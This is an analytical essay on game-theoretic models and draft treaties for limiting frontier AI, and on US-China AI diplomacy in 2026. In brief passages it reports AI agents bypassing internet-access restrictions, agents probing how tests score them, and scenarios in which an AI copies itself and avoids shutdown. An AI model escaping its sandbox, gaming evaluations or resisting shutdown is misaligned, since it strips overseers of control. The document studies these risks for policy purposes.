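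The two sides disagree most about whether methods that control today's systems will keep working on much more capable ones. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary security, since the isolation OpenAI relied on failed. It is not much evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because agents that try to find out how a test scores them are still far from being able to overpower humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues found that few events before 2030 would bring their two groups much closer. The question that mattered most was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If governments are like these participants, waiting a few years for evidence may not produce the shared belief the treaty models assume.

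### What the two governments say

By late November 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly put a figure on the risk. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, argues that governments nevertheless worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. Its evidence is that similar items appear in official documents and draft laws. But two governments can list the same danger while one expects a harm of 6 and the other a harm of 3, and in the model the sizes of the expected harms have to add up. The piece describes loss of control as the most debated of the four.

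President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. In an executive order signed in June, he asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release. According to GCSP, the scheme centres on cybersecurity and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A government that expected severe harm from further AI development would probably ask for more.

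Others in Washington are more worried. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An election could therefore change a country's b_i.

Chinese policy has put more emphasis on technical standards. GCSP describes a framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, that has a separate tier for the most advanced systems. It also reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release. These measures show that officials and researchers take the possibility of severe harm seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

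ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that the US and Chinese governments issued after their September summit, both of which refer to exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the talks would also cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He later said that Trump and President Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement after their meeting included this.

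Both governments have so far agreed only to measures that require them to give up little AI development, such as talking, testing and warning each other of accidents. Countries would do the same if the harms they each expect added up to less than c. They might also do so if they were privately more worried but hoped the other would hold back first. We can't tell from the two governments' public statements which explanation is right.

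## Models and drafts of AI agreements

Economists designed most of the earlier treaty models for pollution. Those models leave out the competition between countries to build AI first and the possibility that a country will break an agreement in secret. Models written for AI include one or both of these features, usually with only two countries. The models below differ in how they treat uncertainty, but none includes risk-averse governments.

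### Racing against an unknown rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. They find that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more mixed conclusion. It models two countries that each trade safety for speed. Speed raises a country's chance of winning the race, but also the chance of a disaster that hurts both. The paper compares three cases: neither country knows either one's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both.

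In this model, learning about a rival's progress can make countries more or less careful. If one country is far ahead, both can be careful, but if they are close, both cut corners. Open information can still make the race safer overall, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The countries care only about their average payoff, and they are uncertain about each other, not about how bad a disaster would be.

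An older model does include the perceived chance of disaster. LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models groups of actors who can either follow an agreed set of AI guidelines, which requires some sacrifice, or ignore it. If too few follow it, everyone risks a loss. The actors tend to copy others who are doing better, with some randomness, rather than calculate what is best for them, so they have no explicit attitude to risk.

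Cooperation is most likely in this model when groups are small, following the guidelines requires little sacrifice and actors think failure would probably hurt them. In Barrett's linear model, by contrast, fewer parties join the treaty when the harm is greater. The results differ because this model requires a minimum number of actors to cooperate to avoid the loss, as in the threshold games described earlier. The model was a response to the many voluntary ethics codes of its time, and it does not cover secret violations or rival states.

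### When a pause serves both sides

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether each country would do better to keep racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) depends on how bad a loss of control would be. People often object to a moratorium on the grounds that racing would serve each country better.

In one model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both get −C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing country wins and zero if a pausing country wins. A pausing country can still win, so "pausing" here means slow, perfectly safe development, which is a generous assumption.

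Suppose the two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). With the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both pausing and both racing are stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
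- If C is above 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

A large lead changes this. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both countries behave alike, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races unless C is above about 3.9, because racing gives it the best chance of winning.

When uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds for equal countries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes attractive even when a catastrophe would be much less harmful. The uncertainty parameter measures how much luck affects the race, and when luck matters more, a country gains less by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues interpret the parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formulas don't quite represent that, because one of the two countries always wins.

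Uncertainty about the harm, C, does not change these thresholds as long as the average of C stays the same. But C is measured in utility, so a government that dreads the worst outcomes would in effect have a higher C and be more willing to pause.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see C as high. Most of the official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Concern about the risk can therefore also fall. Roussel and colleagues leave disagreement about C, and uncertainty about which country is ahead, to future work.

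### An agreement with a clock

The most detailed of these models, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), is about how long a pause could last. A leader and a follower both agree to stop improving their AI systems while continuing safety research. Either could break the agreement in secret, and the other would need to find out in time to restart its own programme.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

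The time available to respond shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. Both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After two years of compliance, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

The payoffs come from assumed values for survival, control over the future and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them gets away with a secret advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff, before paying for monitoring, is then:

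| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Secretly advance, with no response | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Wait while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country would advance regardless of what the other did, and both would end up with a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can prevent this because a country that detects a secret advance restarts its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country that restarts gets 1.0 instead of 0.6.

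Let m be the average number of detections a month while a secret programme is running, and let w be the number of months in which a response would still be in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383.

Each country also has to find the agreement worth its cost. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from it:

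| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Most the countries would pay for (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two limits meet when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than accept what deterrence requires.

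Gan then tests two improvements. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and can verify it, the chance of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 percent. The pause is then worth more, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until at least month 31.8. The model doesn't run past that point because the pause is due to end after 36 months, and a secret programme that started later wouldn't have time to catch up.

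Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it. Cooperation ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if restarting development after a detection takes a month, and in month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. Countries closer to parity have less time to respond. For two equally capable countries, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a secret programme needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, and can't begin if a six-month lead is enough.

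These dates are illustrations, as Gan says, and nobody has measured the national values or monitoring costs they depend on. The direction of the results seems more reliable. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the same gap in capability gives less warning, so monitoring has to improve or the agreement has to limit computing power as well.

Even so, the agreement would give each country little assurance that a rival's secret advance would fail. At the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time. If both countries paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, an advance at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching a rival would not accept those odds.

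The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the example, a follower that cheated for all 36 months would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach AI that surpasses human experts first, because it develops faster once it restarts.

How much a pause reduces the danger also depends on whether the first country to reach that level can end the danger from the other's systems. Assuming it can, a 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. Otherwise, the chance after the pause is still 79 percent.

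### When the estimated risk changes

The governments in this model are risk-neutral, so only their average estimate of the danger matters. A change in that average has a large effect. These are the results when we change only the chance of catastrophe if both countries race:

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Months to catch up needed for cooperation | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
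| 30% | 10.3 | about month 6 |
| 40% (the main example) | 6.9 | month 18.9 |
| 50% | 4.9 | about month 28 |
| 55% | – | never |

Fear of a race helps the agreement up to a point, because countries will do more to avoid one. But when the risk from a race is above about 53 percent, a country would rather let its rival get ahead than restart its own programme. The rival knows this, so monitoring no longer deters it.

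Gan finds the same problem when using the risks from the scenario that supplies most of the other inputs. In that scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the threat to restart isn't credible, because safety research during the pause hasn't yet made a race survivable enough. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

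Disagreement about the risk can also shorten an agreement. If the leader puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 50 percent and the follower puts it at 30 percent, the follower is more tempted to cheat and will give up less to prevent a catastrophe. The agreement can then last only about 6 months, the same as if both believed the lower figure.

If both governments have constant absolute risk aversion with A = 0.2, the catch-up time needed for cooperation falls from 6.9 months to about 2.5, or to about 5.5 if a coin toss decides who gets control when neither side has cheated successfully. The agreement lasts longer in both cases because a secret advance doubles the chance of catastrophe, which makes it less attractive to risk-averse governments.

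The apparent contradiction with Boucher and Bramoullé arises because the mechanism that reduces participation in their model can't operate with only two countries. In the five-country example, a third country left because it could rely on the other two. When one of only two countries leaves, no agreement remains for it to rely on.

### A draft that prohibits large training runs

The models don't specify which activities a treaty would restrict. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found. They say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

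The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

For further training of an existing model, the prohibition begins at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues come close to planning for the worst case. They choose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting a limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

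Limiting computation wouldn't be enough, because better training methods let developers do more with the same amount, so the draft also restricts research into those methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would take about 240 times as much computation today. The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

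Under the draft, members would counter free-riding by denying outsiders access to AI chips, and could also impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force to stop anyone, inside or outside the agreement, from building superintelligence. Countries outside this treaty wouldn't be free to run at the cap, as outsiders are in the linear model. But members would have to be willing to attack a country that might have nuclear weapons, and the draft can't guarantee that.

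### What the draft does with new evidence

The United States and China would initially run the agreement through a two-member executive council, with a technical body below it. The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits still made sense. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director could change the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. The council would also hold a review conference every three years.

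These rules favour whatever limits are already in force. Both governments must agree to loosen the limits or to tighten them for more than 30 days. If they revise their estimates of the risk by different amounts, the less worried government can block lasting tightening and the more worried one can block loosening. A sudden warning would get a quick response, but the response would last only if both governments found the warning convincing.

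The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have a record, going back years, of solving problems in making AI systems do what people intend.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology are in place.
- An internationally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

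A country that no longer considered the danger serious could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. By design, it would gain very little by leaving, because it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and other members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might reach such an agreement in six stages:

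1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give advance notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
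5. Countries use the time to solve the technical and social problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. They build it safely.

They present this as one possible path and don't recommend it over others. It lets governments take the less demanding early steps while they are still unsure about the risk, but development continues during the first three stages. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring than controlling who trains it. Chips would also have spread further by then.

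### When to relax the limits

Most proposals to limit AI are for temporary limits, but give little detail about when the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares seven kinds of conditions for relaxing a limit on training computation. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed the agreement, and that some countries with less AI capability have not.

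The comparison uses four criteria: how accurate a condition is, how verifiable it is, how much freedom it leaves to governments, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if there is little room for argument about whether it has been met.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
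|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

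These grades are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. The absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although a quiet period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately.

Progress in safety is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well. Governments could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen far enough, but they might disagree with the answer because they worried about different dangers or were more or less cautious than the experts. A narrower question, such as whether a system can withstand a fixed number of hours of attempted misuse, would have a clearer answer but cover only part of the risk.

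Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. This resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on specific measures, but Finke's limits would apply from the start. If governments couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

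A lasting disagreement about the risk would have very different results under the two drafts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits would stay in force unless both governments agreed to lift them. Under Finke's draft, the limits would end unless governments agreed on conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse to agree and let them end. This may make countries more willing to sign Finke's draft, but it gives less protection if the evidence is still unclear after five years.

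Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. A longer notice period could keep them in an agreement that no longer protected them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

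A four-month notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements, and a third of the 12 months in the other draft. A short period protects members against outsiders, but also makes it easier for a member to leave when its own view of the risk changes. Even four months could become too long if construction speeds up.

Past treaties offer little guidance on ending the limits once they have served their purpose. None of the agreements that Finke surveys defines success. Many of them have a clause that lets a country leave early, and such clauses have caused disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

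### What governments and companies have agreed

Existing agreements are much weaker than either draft. Roussel and colleagues recount that, at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. In 2024, the United States and China reached an understanding that limits the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat this understanding as a foundation for their first stage.

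The two governments went a little further in 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November they discussed testing and human control of military decisions, as described in the last section. These steps roughly match the early stages in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but they don't include exchanging confidential reports or giving advance notice of training runs. By late November, neither government had agreed to limit training.

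An incident channel could change both governments' estimates of the risk at about the same time, which would help if disagreement is preventing a stronger agreement. But a warning sent through it wouldn't oblige either government to act.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Going by the published description, the accord might help companies and the government notice a rising risk, but it doesn't specify how far a company must slow down in response.

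Companies have also made promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it and called for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The two companies have not agreed on what evaluators could require a company to do if they found something alarming.

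Promises to pause development have proved harder to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Countries in the race models reason the same way, holding back only when they are far enough ahead.

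Evidence can still change what a company does. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents bypassed restrictions on their internet access. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. But OpenAI alone would decide when to resume, and its competitors had not promised to pause with it.

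## Whether the results hold for frontier AI

Boucher and Bramoullé's result requires several similar countries that each gain from the harmful activity, share the harm, dislike risk and can see what the others are doing. Frontier AI fits only part of this description, and the differences don't all change the prediction in the same direction. The most important difference is that only a few countries can build the most capable systems.

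### A world of two powers

Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two states on the grounds that so few places have the computing infrastructure and talent for frontier AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed a similar view in May 2026, when he said that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

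Let c be 10 and b be 3 or 6 as before, with the mild value twice as likely, but let there be only two countries:

| | Mild harm (b = 3) | Severe harm (b = 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run at the cap | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Both cut by half | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Risk-neutral powers don't sign an agreement, because running at the cap gives the best average outcome. If the powers are cautious, uncertainty raises effort in this example without reducing participation. By the earlier formula, two cautious powers will accept total activity of 0.462/A. At A = 0.462 that total is 1, so each power cuts its activity by half. Each values this outcome as much as a guaranteed 0.5, compared with a guaranteed 0.12 for running at the cap. Neither leaves, because both would then return to the cap.

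This takes a lot of caution. At A = 0.462, a country would give up about 3.5 to avoid a coin toss in which it wins or loses 5, and below A = 0.231 the two powers cut nothing. However cautious they are, they never stop development completely. With no outsiders there is no background risk, so cutting almost all development leaves them almost perfectly safe, and a little development is worth having again.

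The example also breaks the model's condition that full cooperation is worthwhile even when the harm is mild. This requires n × b_L to exceed c, but here n × b_L is only 6 and c is 10. Restoring the condition removes the effect. With two countries and the same c, b would have to lie between 5 and 10 in every case. Restraint would then always benefit the pair, and both would sign and stop regardless of whether they knew b or were cautious. With two powers, uncertainty therefore raises effort only if development is worth more on average than the harm it does to both of them. This could apply to two governments that expect AI to turn out well but can't rule out severe harm.

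Both powers have to be cautious, though. For an agreement, the levels of harm they act on must add up to more than 10, as they must when two governments hold different beliefs about the harm. A risk-neutral power treats the harm as 4, and a power that dislikes risk never treats it as worse than 6, so the total is at most 10 if either power is risk-neutral. In that case the other power's caution can't produce an agreement, even if the cautious power offers a fixed payment in return for one.

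### A third country at the frontier

Adding one more country brings back the loss of participation. The table compares the treaty when everyone knows that b is 4 with the treaty when b is 3 or 6 and A = 0.462:

| Countries at the frontier | Signatories, b known | Total effort, b known | Signatories, b uncertain | Total effort, b uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
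| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With three countries, the third stays out once A is above about 0.21. As in the five-country example, it does so because the others stop even if it doesn't. Uncertainty therefore helps with two frontier powers but hurts with three.

Roussel and colleagues think more states may become able to build superintelligence, and they expect that having more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. They don't work out how, but the table suggests one way.

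A weaker third country does less damage. Suppose it stays outside the agreement and can manage only half as much development as either leader. The leaders still want a total of 1, so each cuts by 0.75 instead of 0.5, which fully offsets the third country's development.

When a third country is the two leaders' equal and stays out of the agreement, each leader's position is worth a guaranteed −4.5, down from 0.5 with only two powers. That gives the leaders a strong reason to keep others away from the frontier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Bessent described a similar goal for the planned talks, a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these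 models", according to TAG24. The two governments could agree to that without limiting their own AI development.

Developers may also move their work to places with lighter rules, a risk Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Suppose a quarter of what two members cut reappears in the third country. Each unit of restraint then spares the pair at most 9 in harm, less than the 10 they give up, so they do nothing however cautious they are. This can make the larger treaty work, because the third country can no longer rely on the other two to make cuts and has to sign. Once all three have signed, developers have nowhere left to go in this example, though in practice they could usually move to a fourth country.

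### Whether restraint is a sacrifice

The theory assumes that b_H is below c, so a country acting alone always gains from the activity. For AI, harm in the severe case may be far higher than that. If b is 3 with probability 8/9 and 12 with probability 1/9, the average harm is still 4, and a power acting alone still gains 6 on average from a unit of development. But two powers with A = 0.462 would hold their combined activity to about 0.8, instead of 2, without any treaty. A treaty would lower it to about 0.2. With five countries, the total without a treaty would still be about 0.8, although the model doesn't determine which countries would cut back.

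A government that feared the severe case so much that it expected to lose more than it gained from its own country's AI development would restrain its developers even without an agreement. The nearest thing to evidence of such fear is the change in Washington in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos and withheld it from public release. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Trump administration had been "far more laissez-faire" about AI but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House then explored an emergency channel with Beijing, but a government that expected a net loss would presumably have gone further.

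The model also assumes that the value of development doesn't depend on what a rival does, but the usual argument against restraint is about rivals. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post that disputes this argument, summarizes it as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba had announced over $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence.

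A power that fears falling behind gives up less by stopping development jointly than by stopping alone. Suppose that half the value of development, 5 out of 10, comes from being ahead of the other power. A power that stops alone gives up all 10. If both stop, neither falls behind, and each gives up only 5. Both would want to stop even if they knew that the harm was mild, because stopping together would spare each of them 6 in harm, more than the 5 it gives up.

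Rivalry also makes betrayal worse for the power that stops. If the harm is 4 and the other power carries on, the one that stopped gets −9, compared with −4 without the rivalry. Roussel and colleagues' two thresholds for equal countries fall if the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize. A country then matches its rival's pause once the damage from a catastrophe exceeds 0.8 (down from 1.6), and pauses even if its rival races once the damage exceeds 5.9 (down from 8.9).

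Adding a third equal competitor also changes the result. If two of the three stop, they fall behind the third, so each gives up 7.5. That is still less than the 8 in harm each avoids when b is 4, so the two act and the third stays out. Without the rivalry, all three would have signed.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and call the race a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it were sure that the other would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The two-power example would become a trust dilemma if development were worth 10 while the rival was developing but only 3 once the rival had stopped. With b at 4, neither would resume alone. Uncertainty about the harm would make cautious powers still less willing to resume, and the main threat to the agreement would be doubt about whether the other side would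 hold back.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage. This could weaken their argument, because that advantage looks more tempting when a rival has stopped racing. They reply that trying to gain it would risk a war between great powers, loss of control of the system and damage to liberal democracy. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how large governments think those risks are, which is disputed.

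*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly leaves the answer open. In its model, exactly one of two countries develops the technology first, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both are likely to choose the faster pace when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still choose the faster pace, but cooperation becomes more stable.

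### Value and danger together

When Boucher and Bramoullé let the value of the activity vary, they assume that it is independent of the harm. For AI the two probably move together, and it isn't obvious in which direction. The most capable systems may be both the most useful and the most dangerous. On the other hand, a system that its builder can't control may be dangerous and not much use. In the two-power example, with the average value of development kept at 10 and A = 0.462, the difference is large:

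| How value and harm are related | c if harm is mild | c if harm is severe | Effort of each power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is fixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous systems are more useful | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Dangerous systems are less useful | 11.5 | 7 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the extra value exactly offsets the extra harm. Two powers at the cap get 2 each either way, so they face no risk and need no insurance. In the third row, high harm comes with low benefits, and restraint protects against both. Evidence that dangerous systems are also unreliable tools would therefore help an agreement more than evidence of danger alone. Impressive demonstrations of dangerous capability might help rather little, because they also show the benefits.

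### Whether governments are cautious

In the basic model, uncertainty changes nothing if governments are risk-neutral about the harm and no evidence arrives before they act. Boucher and Bramoullé argue that governments ought to be risk-averse about correlated global risks. Their claim is about what would serve citizens, and governments may behave differently.

Climate policy gives mixed evidence. In the 2001 dispute over the Kyoto Protocol, the European Commission reasoned like a cautious signatory in the model. President Bush did not, though he may have been cautious about the cost of cutting emissions.

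Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, which shows that rivals can restrain themselves when the stakes are very high. But it doesn't show that they were risk-averse, because a risk-neutral government would also sign a treaty that it expected to gain from on average. To demonstrate risk aversion, we would need to see a government accept restraint that it expected to lose from on average, as the two cautious powers do in the example. We can't identify such a case without knowing what the government expected.

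Gan also cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. If so, governments have often treated exposure to a rival as a greater risk than the weapons. A very risk-averse government can therefore refuse any limits because it fears that exposure more.

The Chinese delegation at the first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, seems to have had similar priorities. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that it dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan said that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments reached an understanding on nuclear weapons later that year, but it required them to give up little AI development, so it doesn't show how much either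 would give up for safety.

Alarm about Mythos in both capitals prompted discussion of an emergency channel in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but this doesn't settle how averse to risk the two governments are. A cautious government would have acted on the possibility of such a system, whereas these two began to act only after somebody had built one. Their response looks more like the result of a higher estimate of b than of a strong dislike of risk.

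A government's choices also depend on domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues note that a US administration faces an election every four years, which favours short-term decisions over rational long-term ones. A leader who expects a catastrophe to come after leaving office may act as if it hardly mattered. Voters could push the other way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. The survey is evidence of worry, but it doesn't measure how much advantage over China the respondents would give up to feel safer.

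Taken together, this is weak evidence for an assumption that everything else depends on. Governments seem likely to dislike the risk of falling behind at least as much as the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### When one outsider is enough

In the linear model, each country adds its own share to the harm, so one country's restraint always reduces the total a little. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "weakest link" case, in which unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, much as an uncontrolled outbreak in one country can spread to all the others.

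In the extreme version with five countries, all five suffer the full damage if any of them develops AI, and further development adds nothing to it. The damage is 6 with probability 2/3 and 15 with probability 1/3, for an average of 9. A treaty is useless if even one outsider develops AI, because each member gives up 10 and suffers the damage anyway. Uncertainty about the damage can't make members do more, since their restraint doesn't reduce it.

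If all five countries have stopped and one considers starting again, it would gain 10 and suffer 9 on average, so it would go ahead if it were risk-neutral. It would decide against it narrowly at A = 0.12 and clearly at A = 0.2. Uncertainty therefore helps keep all five in the treaty, and none can free-ride, because a country that resumes brings the whole damage on itself.

The outcome then depends on the least worried country. If four countries are strongly risk-averse and the fifth is risk-neutral, the fifth resumes development and the other four have no reason to hold back. The same happens if the fifth believes the damage will be small. A company or criminal group that obtained a dangerous system might not weigh the damage to any country. Members of such a treaty would need a way to stop an outsider by force or by denying it chips, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research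 Institute proposes.

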